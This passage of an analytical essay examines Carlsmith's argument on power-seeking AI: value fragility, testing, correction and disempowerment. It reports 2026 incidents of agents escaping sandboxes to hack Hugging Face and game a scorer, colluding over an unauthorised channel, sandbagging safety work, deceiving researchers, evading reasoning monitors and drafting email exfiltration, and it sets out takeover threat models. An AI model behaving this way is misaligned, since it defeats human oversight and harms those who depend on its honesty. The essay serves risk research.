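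Fragility matters much more when a takeover attempt might well fail. An AI may dislike a future shaped by human values, just as people usually worry that they would dislike one shaped by an AI's. Suppose people stay in control and use advanced technology to pursue their own values to the limit. If values are fragile, an AI with slightly different values will find the result almost worthless. Its best benign option might then be worth 0.10 instead of 0.99, and it would have reason to risk a takeover attempt that it would otherwise have rejected.

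Whether values are fragile matters most for AIs whose goals are nearly right. An AI that wants only paperclips will be disappointed by a human future either way. An AI with a slightly odd concept of helpfulness may be very happy with that future if small differences in values have only small effects on how it rates the outcome, but may find it worthless if the effects are large. If values are fragile, an AI whose goals are slightly wrong can therefore have much the same incentive to take over as one whose goals are badly wrong.

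It is far from clear that values are fragile enough for slightly wrong goals to lead an AI to seek power. Carlsmith thinks the usual examples and abstract arguments don't show clearly enough when to expect this fragility. He also finds it a little strange to imagine AIs reasoning in such philosophical terms, though he expects that sufficiently intelligent ones would recognise fragility if it were real.

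Even if values are fragile, an AI's benign option might still be good by its own standards, because some goals are easy to satisfy. An AI that wanted the world to contain at least one paperclip could leave people in charge of everything else. Carlsmith also considers an AI that gets 99 percent of the value possible for it from a very small amount of resources, and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1 percent. People could nearly satisfy such an AI while giving up very little. And an AI that cares only about the next few years may not mind what people do with the galaxies later, because human values will not have been pushed to their limit within those years.

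Success might also be worth less to the AI than it seems. If an AI can take over only with the help of many other AIs, each with slightly different values, it may have to share the result with them. Suppose sharing reduces the value of success from 1 to 0.2. If a benign option is worth 0.10 and failure is worth nothing, the chance of success the AI needs to justify an attempt rises from 10 percent to 50 percent.

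People can also influence whether an AI would choose to seek power. Some people care about how things go for others by those others' own standards, and this concern might extend to AIs. Carlsmith puts more weight on institutions that would credibly commit people to sharing some power or resources, so that an AI could expect a tolerable future without a takeover. Similar arrangements already help people live with others whose ideal futures they might dislike. A commitment would help only if the AI believed it, and Carlsmith does not try to work out how people could make it believable.

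### From motive to a trillion dollars of damage

The premise on power-seeking requires more than a motive to seek power. Someone must deploy an APS system with problematic objectives, the system must receive inputs on which it seeks power, and the total damage from all such systems must exceed $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. That is about fifty times the direct costs of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion for.

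This could happen without any single system attempting a takeover. An AI might steal money, copy itself to other computers or mislead the people who could switch it off, and the harm from many such systems could add up. These smaller bids for power gain less than a takeover would, but they may be much more likely to succeed. Most would still fall far short of threatening the world. Carlsmith gives the example of a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions.

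Carlsmith calls the inputs on which a system would seek power its *bad inputs*. If the system meets one in testing, its developers have a good chance of noticing and correcting the problem, although a capable enough system might hide its behaviour or escape. If it meets its first bad input only after deployment, it already has real influence. It may have behaved well in every test without deceiving anyone, because none of the tests offered the kind of opportunity it later found in deployment.

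An AI whose goals are nearly right is more likely to be deployed than one whose goals are badly wrong. An AI that ignores instructions or constantly tampers with its own rewards is of little use, and even a careless company would probably notice the problem. An AI whose goals are almost the same as its developers' behaves as they intend on nearly every input they think to try.

Suppose developers build 100 flawed systems, 50 with slightly wrong goals and 50 with grossly wrong goals, and testing exposes 10 of the first group and 45 of the second. Of the 45 flawed systems that remain, 40 have slightly wrong goals. Any test that catches grossly wrong goals more easily than slightly wrong ones will also raise the share of slightly wrong goals among the flawed systems it misses.

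An AI with grossly wrong goals can also pass if it understands the test and has a reason to behave well. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much more intelligent than people and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees don't care about helping humans, but the rewards make them behave well, and they can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan election campaigns. In a pandemic, it would be very hard not to use them. As more people came to depend on them, the chimpanzees would have more chances to get food and entertainment faster by seizing power.

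The flawed systems that reach the market could therefore be of two kinds. Some would have goals that are only slightly wrong, and would have little reason to seek power on a large scale unless values are fragile or power is very easy to get. Others would have alien goals and a stronger motive to seek power, but they would have needed enough skill, or the right incentives, to pass their tests. If values are not fragile, testing should make the premise less likely to be true, because many of the flaws it misses will be fairly harmless. Testing would give much less protection if the systems that passed were mostly skilled deceivers.

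Carlsmith expects some developers to deploy such systems even if others are careful. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64 percent. In practice their chances would not be independent, since they might share methods that were all safe or all flawed. Competition could make each of them less cautious, because a rival can get ahead while they work on safety. But Carlsmith points out that drug companies also compete to be first, and this has not led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market pressure prevent it.

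A reader who has already raised the probability of alignment difficulty because few goals are safe should not, for the same reason, also raise the probability that a deployed system would seek power. Fragility can still matter separately, because it affects how strongly a nearly aligned system would want power once deployed.

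## Does a narrow target make power-seeking more likely to end in human disempowerment?

Carlsmith's fifth premise applies only if deployed AIs have already sought power in unintended ways and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. The premise is that this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith gives it a 40 percent probability, so he thinks people are somewhat more likely than not to keep or regain control.

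Carlsmith's discussion of the premise doesn't mention the size of the target. It focuses on *correction*, his term for people noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it from gaining or keeping any. This would sometimes be easy, as when a laboratory catches an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder if the AI had copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world.

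### What makes correction succeed or fail

Fast growth in AI abilities makes correction harder. People have less time to learn from one failure before they face a more capable system, and a lead of a few months gives a developer or an AI a larger advantage. Earlier writers often made the danger depend on a sudden leap in abilities, or on one AI pulling far ahead. Carlsmith thinks both could make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without either.

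Weak systems give people practice because they are easier to stop than strong ones and worse at judging what they can get away with. Carlsmith therefore expects some of them to lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission while people can still contain them. He calls such failures *warning shots* and would rather they came early, but he doubts they would be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some developers may carry on regardless. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which has continued to grow as a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were forming a consensus by the 1980s. More capable AIs would also make fewer visible mistakes even if their goals were no better, so a fall in incidents could be misleading.

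An AI that seeks power also has to get it from whoever holds it. It may need money, computing power, human helpers, or factories it can run remotely, and much of this is hard to hide. An AI could outperform every individual expert and still be no match for a large organisation with the best available technology. Carlsmith expects that technology to include AIs that help people detect and resist other AIs.

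A serious incident could also lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Carlsmith points out that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. This kind of feedback works less well if safe methods put developers at a competitive disadvantage. If a safe AI does only half as much work as a risky one, careful developers will fall behind careless ones unless something makes everybody accept that loss of output. An AI might also behave well long after deployment because a rebellion isn't yet worth the risk, then change course once other failures have thrown society into disorder.

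### How a narrow target could make correction harder

A narrow target could make correction harder in three ways. More of the world's AIs might fail, people might have fewer trustworthy AIs to help them, and attempts to repair an AI might be more likely to miss the target. Carlsmith supplies parts of each argument, but the connection to a narrow target is a reconstruction.

Suppose ten companies each deploy one powerful AI. The table compares a 20 percent chance that each AI seeks power with a 90 percent chance, which might result if the target were very narrow and the companies aimed poorly.

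| Chance that each AI seeks power | Independent failures: at least one AI seeks power | Independent failures: at least eight do | AIs that all succeed or fail together: all ten seek power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.008% | 20% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 93% | 90% |

In the 20 percent case with independent failures, at least one AI will probably seek power, but most will probably not. People could switch to the ones that don't and use them to help contain the ones that do. If all ten companies relied on the same flawed method, there would probably be no failure, but any failure would involve every AI. In the 90 percent case, nearly all the AIs fail even if the failures are independent.

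Widespread failure can come from a narrow target or from a shared method. Carlsmith writes that the human position would be "tenuous" if basically all the most capable AIs were seeking power and also drove most scientific and economic growth. He suggests this could happen if nobody had an alignment method that kept working as AIs became more capable and didn't put its users at a disadvantage. He also allows for correlation between different companies' systems, but doesn't attribute it to a shortage of acceptable goals.

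Even if nearly all AIs missed the target, they might have many different wrong goals and compete rather than work together. That could delay a takeover by any single AI, but it wouldn't necessarily help people. No single human rules the world, as Carlsmith observes, but humans still have far more power than chimpanzees.

### Would people have AIs to help them?

If few AIs had acceptable goals, people might have to face the rest without much help from AIs. But an AI doesn't need to be safe in every situation to help. Carlsmith's list of possible defences includes specialised systems, AIs with short-term goals, and AIs that behave well only in some contexts. An AI that couldn't be trusted to run a national power grid might still be very good at finding the grid's security holes.

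OpenAI used AIs in this way in September 2026, when it had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company then fixed. The agents did useful defensive work although no one had shown that their goals were good in general.

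A helper can also fail without seeking power. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model at the time of the tests, sometimes quietly did less than researchers had asked. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes an experiment with pairs of programming tasks whose code was technically identical. Names and comments presented one version as AI safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. Astra completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety version and 16 percent for the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

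OpenAI thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution. The gap almost disappeared when researchers excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning contained an ethical concern, however brief, and they found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research. They couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning. Either way, a team that relied on such a model might conclude that a safety method didn't work when the model had not tried very hard. This is an example of slightly wrong goals making correction harder, but it doesn't show how many goals would be acceptable.

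### When a repair changes only the behaviour

Carlsmith warns that some repairs may be "band-aids", which change what an AI does but not the objective behind it. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

A narrow target might make such repairs more common. A developer who trains away one kind of misbehaviour will probably leave the AI with another bad goal if nearly every alternative is bad, whereas even a crude repair may work if most alternatives are acceptable. But Carlsmith's example, like the maze with the green arrow, is a problem of aim, because developers can punish only the lies they detect, however common honest goals may be.

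A wide target also wouldn't remove most of the other obstacles to correction. It wouldn't slow the growth of AI abilities, protect computer networks or stop companies from competing. It might make safe methods cheaper, since developers could be less precise, but constant monitoring would still cost money. A single AI with bad goals could also do enormous harm if it spread faster than people could respond. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This is a forecast, and Amodei was calling for slower development, but the danger he describes would require only one badly misaligned group of AIs.

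### Sharing power with AIs that people can't remove

People who fail to fully correct a misaligned AI could still keep some power. Carlsmith considers cases in which people can't remove such an AI, or could do so only with terrible consequences. An AI might have so many hidden copies that removing them all would require shutting down the internet. People might then reach a compromise with it or confine its influence to one area.

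If such an arrangement lasted, the fifth premise would be false, because people would not have permanently lost power. Carlsmith doubts it would last. An AI with long-term goals that had already gained power without permission would still have reason to seek more, and would keep having opportunities to get it.

The narrow-target claim has less force here, because people can bargain with an agent whose goals they would never choose to give it, such as an AI whose goals would be satisfied by a single paperclip. The bargain would last only if each side gained from it and had enough power to leave the other worse off for breaking it. The second condition is harder to maintain than the first if AIs continue to improve and people do not.

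### A warning shot in July 2026

Events in 2026 partly test Carlsmith's account of correction. In July, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking abilities, AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later called the intrusion a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have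 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

This failure became a shared one as the agents influenced each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the unauthorised channel. Among the 533 that had been using it for at least a few hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Bad behaviour can therefore spread through communication, which the table above doesn't allow for. This spread could turn a few scattered failures into a shared one even if most AIs would have behaved well alone.

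Other companies had similar problems. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own AIs had gone rogue, and Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists intrusions by Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini after people made mistakes setting up test environments. This suggests that failures at different companies are not independent. But companies that reward AIs for completing difficult tasks and test them in poorly isolated environments could all have this problem, whether acceptable goals are rare or common.

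An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, in the form of unauthorised messages and internet access, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these were. They closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the affected system. On July 8, the day they finished, agents regained internet access and began to communicate again. The attack on Hugging Face started three days later. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on July 19, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

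Some of this delay was avoidable. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. It later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and controls. The same model can be far safer in one setting than in another, which supports Carlsmith's emphasis on the inputs a system actually receives.

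### Pauses, repairs and a shelved release

OpenAI announced in August that it had responded to the intrusion by pausing reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. It also moved staff to safety work, required more monitoring, and began to reward models for stopping safely when a task was impossible. The last change addresses a likely cause of the intrusion, since OpenAI had found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating.

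In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It resumed on October 1, after eleven days. The repairs ANI describes are mainly better security, monitoring and ways to shut systems down. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

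Late that month, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. This is the kind of feedback that Carlsmith hoped for, because tests exposed misbehaviour and the company accepted a commercial cost to avoid deploying the system.

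Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after a delay of less than two months, while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults of the model it shelved.

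The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested it on a version of the hacking tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated most of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in at least half of its attempts Astra's reasoning discussed how its work would be graded, so it may have behaved well because it recognised a test. OpenAI partly conceded the point in a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), acknowledging that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

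A safety measure may even have caused a different kind of misbehaviour. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's suspicion that this came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. OpenAI is not certain of the cause. If it is right, the result is what one might expect if the target were narrow, but a badly designed training task could have had the same effect with a wide target.

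Investigators would have to trace the behaviour back through training to tell these explanations apart. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded both the behaviour's origin in training and the company's planned repairs. Shortly before that agreement, METR had called for investigations that also cover whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

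### From lost control to permanent disempowerment

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and pointed out that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The takeover was temporary. OpenAI ended the runs and locked away the main model involved. It still owned the machines, and nobody depended on those agents to run a hospital or a bank.

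The fifth premise concerns a much worse situation, in which people may rely on AIs so heavily that switching them off would itself be a disaster. The agents in July obtained some private data and passwords, but they were mainly pursuing a test score. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents were hiding their actions to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

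OpenAI's success in stopping them is therefore weak evidence that people could stop a more capable AI that was planning to stay in power. The failed repair in early July is equally weak evidence that they couldn't, because the company did not yet understand the problem. The events do support the narrower conclusions that developers will sometimes pause training or cancel a product after a warning, which makes correction more likely, but also that they may resume competing within weeks, before outsiders have checked the repairs.

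The causes that OpenAI identified were cheating that was rewarded, impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, agents that adopted each other's goals, and gaps in its monitoring and security. All of these could occur with a wide target, so they provide little support for raising the 40 percent on the ground that acceptable goals are rare. A better reason to raise it would be evidence that retrained models pass the new tests but return to the old behaviour when they no longer expect to be checked.

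## Would a future run by nearly aligned AI be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs took power without permission and practically all of humanity lost it for good. The remaining uncertainty is how valuable a future shaped by the AIs' goals would be.

Few readers would dispute the premise if the AIs' goals had nothing to do with anything people value, but it would be much less obvious if those goals were nearly right.

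### Why Carlsmith puts the premise at 95 percent

Carlsmith's 2021 report discusses this premise only briefly. He accepts that people's loss of power could do less harm to the future if the AIs in control would create something good, and he lists several reasons to think they might.

Intelligent systems might come to share similar objectives as they understand more, perhaps because some objectives are right. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, and won't persuade it that it should win. AIs might also converge because agents with different goals often gain by cooperating. Carlsmith finds this possibility harder to assess, but he notes that intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities, and that AIs much more powerful than people might gain little from being nice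 to them.

The AIs might also be conscious, enjoy their lives or get what they want, which could make the future valuable even if people had no say in it. Or they might be partly aligned, and so preserve some of what people care about. Carlsmith mentions these possibilities without examining them.

Whether a future run by nearly aligned AI would be a catastrophe depends partly on whose lives count. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, in which "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create. By that definition, a flourishing civilisation of AIs would not automatically be a catastrophe, though it could be one for someone who cares only about human lives.

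Carlsmith gives the premise a 95 percent probability because he thinks permanent, unintended disempowerment is very likely to ruin the potential value of the future. The earlier premises also support a high figure, though he doesn't spell this out. By this stage of the argument, AIs with problematic objectives have done more than a trillion dollars of damage and removed everyone from power. AIs that cared much about people would have been less likely to do this, so those in control are probably worse than a typical AI with slightly wrong goals.

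### Handing over power and having it taken

Carlsmith stresses that the premise is about unintended disempowerment. He thinks it may eventually be right to share power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones. Some may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and may have just claims to political rights. He denies that his argument relies on a deep human right to power over AIs. If people do share power, he wants them to choose it deliberately, once they understand the stakes, instead of having AIs force it on them.

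A couple might be glad to leave their house to their niece, but she would still wrong them by changing the locks while they were out, even if she looked after the house beautifully.

The example also shows that a lack of consent doesn't settle whether the premise is true, because a wrongful takeover could still lead to a good future. Consent would matter more if much of a future's value to people came from choosing it themselves. It also matters in practice, because people who have permanently lost power can't correct the AI's mistakes, so even a decent AI with one small flaw could act on it indefinitely.

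### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known case that such a flaw would be disastrous is Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that unless the future inherits human morals reliably and in detail, it will "contain almost nothing of worth". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a later post that reintroduced the essay, a future that goes well would still be incomprehensible to us, though interesting.

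In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has every human value except a dislike of boredom. It works out the best possible experience and replays it forever. Each repetition might be wonderful, but Yudkowsky thinks a universe containing nothing else would have lost nearly everything that matters. He makes similar claims about a future without consciousness, and about one in which people live in machines that give them pleasant experiences with no contact with reality.

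These examples show that losing one ingredient of human values could ruin the rest, but not that every small error would. Yudkowsky wrote that some single losses would destroy all value and others would not. However, Carlsmith notes in *An even deeper atheism* that Yudkowsky sometimes suggests that nearly any small change to a precise description of happiness would quickly make the result worse.

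### Extremal Goodhart

A more general argument relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops tracking what people want once someone tries hard to maximise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is merely noisy, so the highest scorer is probably slightly worse than its score suggests, and one can adjust for that. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer relates to the goal in the same way. This is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

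*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen to a model that scores another AI's answers. If longer answers are always better in its training examples, the scoring model may learn that length is good in itself. An AI strongly optimised for a high score will then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. In the experiments, optimising for the learned score at first improved the true score and later reduced it, which the paper attributes mainly to extremal Goodhart. The problem was smaller with larger scoring models.

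Carlsmith applies the same idea to the whole future. An AI's values may agree with ours about ordinary outcomes, but a very powerful AI can search through a vastly larger set. If the agreement breaks down there, the outcome it likes best will be no better for us, on average, than one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing by most human standards. (Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of rocks.)

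*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. The AI's values match its human designers' except that it loves crashes.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
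| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose that before the AI does any optimising, the trains crash once in a thousand times and each of the other outcomes is equally likely. In one of the models that Cross and colleagues use, optimisation of strength *k* multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(*kv*), where *v* is its value to the AI, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With these starting probabilities, the results are:

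| Strength of optimisation (*k*) | Chance of a crash | Average value to the AI | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Moderate optimisation is good for everyone, because it mostly means choosing straight tracks more often. But strong enough optimisation will nearly always produce the AI's favourite outcome, which is the people's least favourite. Someone who saw only the average results up to a strength of 20 might well miss this and ask for stronger optimisation.

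### What "slightly wrong" means

The railway AI is right about three outcomes and as wrong as possible about the fourth. If it were instead never wrong by more than 0.05 about any outcome, it could overrate its favourite by at most 0.05 and underrate the people's favourite by at most 0.05. Its choice could therefore be at most 0.10 worse for them than the best available, however strongly it optimised.

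"Slightly wrong" can therefore mean a little wrong about everything or very wrong about a few things. Only the second kind of error allows strong optimisation to end in disaster, and ordinary testing is likely to miss it because nobody can test every possible outcome.

Cross and colleagues prove how strict a test must be if it only limits how often an AI disagrees with people. If there are finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, allowing disagreement about even one would let through an AI that prefers the worst outcome. The test can allow more disagreement if people consider many outcomes perfect, since the AI would have to be wrong about all of them. If outcomes vary continuously, some catastrophic set of values will pass no matter how strict the test is, because the AI could overrate the worst outcome and a tiny region around it.

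They also consider an AI that cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. For example, a restaurant AI values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it might prefer to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Whether it does depends on which combinations are possible and how it trades one for the other.

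Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these results show only that catastrophic values can pass a test, not that training is likely to produce them. The AI in their continuous example has to be almost exactly right everywhere except in one tiny region, where it is wildly wrong, which they call "not particularly natural". Training may favour simple values, but they found no general estimate of the risk under that assumption, because the answer depends on what counts as simple. Counting arguments about scheming have much the same gap.

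### Carlsmith's conditions

In his 2024 notes on fragility, Carlsmith considers what would have to be true for slightly wrong values to ruin a real future.

The first condition is that the AI optimises very hard. Utilitarians who want the highest total wellbeing would probably agree about most hospital budgets with those who want the highest average. But if each group had a galaxy to fill, the first might create vast numbers of fairly good lives and the second a few ecstatic ones. Carlsmith thinks some extremity of this kind is important to the argument, and he doubts that intelligence alone guarantees it. An AI might give weight to rules as well as results, or it might not maximise anything consistently.

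Researchers have also proposed AIs that avoid extremes. A *quantilizer* picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent of its options instead of always taking the best. In the railway example, this would raise the chance of a crash tenfold, to 1 percent, and give people an average value of about 0.89. That is better than every row in the table, though nobody would accept a railway with that crash risk. Uncertainty about whether the AI has the right measure is a good reason to want a less optimised future, although Carlsmith adds that this seems an odd thing to want, since such a future sounds worse.

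Another condition is that the AI always wants more resources. A paperclip maximiser values its millionth galaxy as much as its first, so leaving anything to people means fewer paperclips. An AI that needs whole galaxies only for its last 1 percent of value would lose about half a percentage point by giving people half of the universe. It might still keep everything to avoid that small loss, but very little concern for people would be enough to make it share. The paperclip maximiser would give up half only if its concern for people outweighed losing half of all the value it could get.

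Much depends on whether the AI cares at all about what others want. Carlsmith calls an agent "nice" if it places some value on how things go for others by their own standards. A nice AI with odd tastes could make a future that was good for people without sharing their values. But its concern has to be strong enough to affect what it does. Carlsmith might like to be nice to every ant, for example, but have too many other priorities for this to change his behaviour. People would also need to be able to do well with the share they received, and the AI would have to understand what they wanted. If it acted on its own idea of what they ought to want, it could leave some of them badly off even while trying to be nice.

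An AI could value a thousand different things and still value nothing that people care about. A varied future isn't necessarily a good one either. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but a future spent computing them could still contain nothing people care about.

### Katja Grace's doubts

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, the researcher Katja Grace was not convinced that any gap between a description of a good future and what is truly good would lose everything. Carlsmith cites her for the point that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences are of very specific kinds. Removing boredom or consciousness altogether would be a large change to a life, even though it may take only a short edit to a list of values.

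John Wentworth replied that the main problem is that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. He accepted that values might not be very fragile in terms of human concepts, but he thought they would be by many simple mathematical measures. This is a good objection to assuming that a nearly right AI must be safe, but it applies equally to the claim that small errors are disastrous, which also depends on what counts as small.

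Grace raised a separate doubt about sudden takeovers. If AIs gradually become a large part of the world's systems and people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the AIs faster than the AIs push the world off course. Another reader, Steve Byrnes, made a related point about corrigible AIs, which would ask permission before doing anything drastic and so let people change direction later. These are good reasons to doubt that small errors in an AI's values will lead to catastrophe overall, but they bear on the earlier premises, because the sixth premise assumes people have already lost the power to correct anything.

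One reviewer of the exchange argued that fragility measures sensitivity, and that it makes no sense to ask how sensitive an outcome is without specifying the process that leads to it. The same flawed system might do much less harm in a society that managed it well. The reviewer also defended a weaker form of Yudkowsky's original claim. A good future uses resources that could serve countless other purposes, so something connected with human values has to steer events towards it. That seems right, but it is mainly a reason not to leave the future to AIs with unrelated goals, and it doesn't establish how close the connection has to be.

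### A future shared by many AIs

Many people find fragility less worrying if no single AI controls everything. For example, an early reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that competition would preserve boredom, because minds in a fast-changing world have to keep learning.

Carlsmith has not found a strong argument that many slightly wrong AIs would be better than one. If one AI is trying to make paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they might divide the universe and each fill their share with what they make. They might also agree to act as if they were a single agent with a mixture of their goals. With more AIs, it is more likely that one shares your values, but if values are fragile, that one would have to share them almost exactly.

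But Carlsmith thinks dividing up the universe is only one possible result. Agents that have to live together may affect each other in healthier ways, which he suggests exploring further. Owen Cotton-Barratt offered some reasons in a comment on Carlsmith's notes. A group might notice what a single mind would overlook, and if that mind decided everything, nothing outside it would correct its errors. Agents in a group also have reason to reward cooperative behaviour, and many human values are broadly cooperative. Cotton-Barratt concluded that value is "kind of fragile" rather than extremely fragile.

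Matthew Barnett made a more concrete case beneath the same notes. He imagined one entirely selfish person in a world where everyone else has different values. Together, the others are billions of times more powerful and could easily take everything this person owns. Laws, moral norms and respect for other people usually stop them, so the selfish person can live quite well. Barnett hopes that misaligned AIs would likewise leave people some autonomy and enough resources for a decent life.

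His example shows that people can do well without controlling the world or sharing the values of those who do. But the selfish person is protected by laws that cover nearly everyone, and can usually offer others something in return. People might have nothing to offer much more powerful AIs. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith finds it unsurprising that people would fare badly if agents indifferent to them held nearly all the power. He concludes that protecting goodness requires enough power, but not a dictatorship.

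If people kept enforceable rights and a secure share of resources, they would still have some power, so Barnett's hope would make the fifth premise false and the sixth irrelevant. If the AIs merely chose to leave people alone, whether the sixth premise held would depend on how much of the future people care about. A selfish person may want only a long and comfortable life, but someone who hoped that human civilisation would spread across the galaxies could consider it an enormous loss to be left with only a comfortable Earth.

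### Fragility between people

The argument from extremal Goodhart is not specific to AI. If it is sound, small differences between people's values should matter in the same way, as Carlsmith observes in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends would happily repeat an ideal experience for ever, or spend their lives in an experience machine, which are futures Yudkowsky thinks would be nearly worthless. Even two people who wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is, and each would then see the other's ideal universe as largely wasted.

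Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track for a while, so it doesn't matter at first which one a passenger takes, but they later separate and end in opposite corners of the region. Similarly, moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but they recommend very different worlds when someone takes them to their logical conclusions.

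Carlsmith expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values if they reflected for long enough. But he considers it a strong and undefended assumption that humans in general would agree closely enough. Anyone who replies with that assumption also has to explain why reflection wouldn't bring some AIs into agreement too.

A reader could therefore accept that most people's ideal futures would be almost worthless to each other, or conclude that the argument exaggerates how fragile values are. Carlsmith leans towards the second view. He thinks a great many people, even if given unlimited power, would create a far better universe than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, some differences in values are fairly harmless even when those values are pursued with unlimited power, and the same could be true of some differences between people and AIs.

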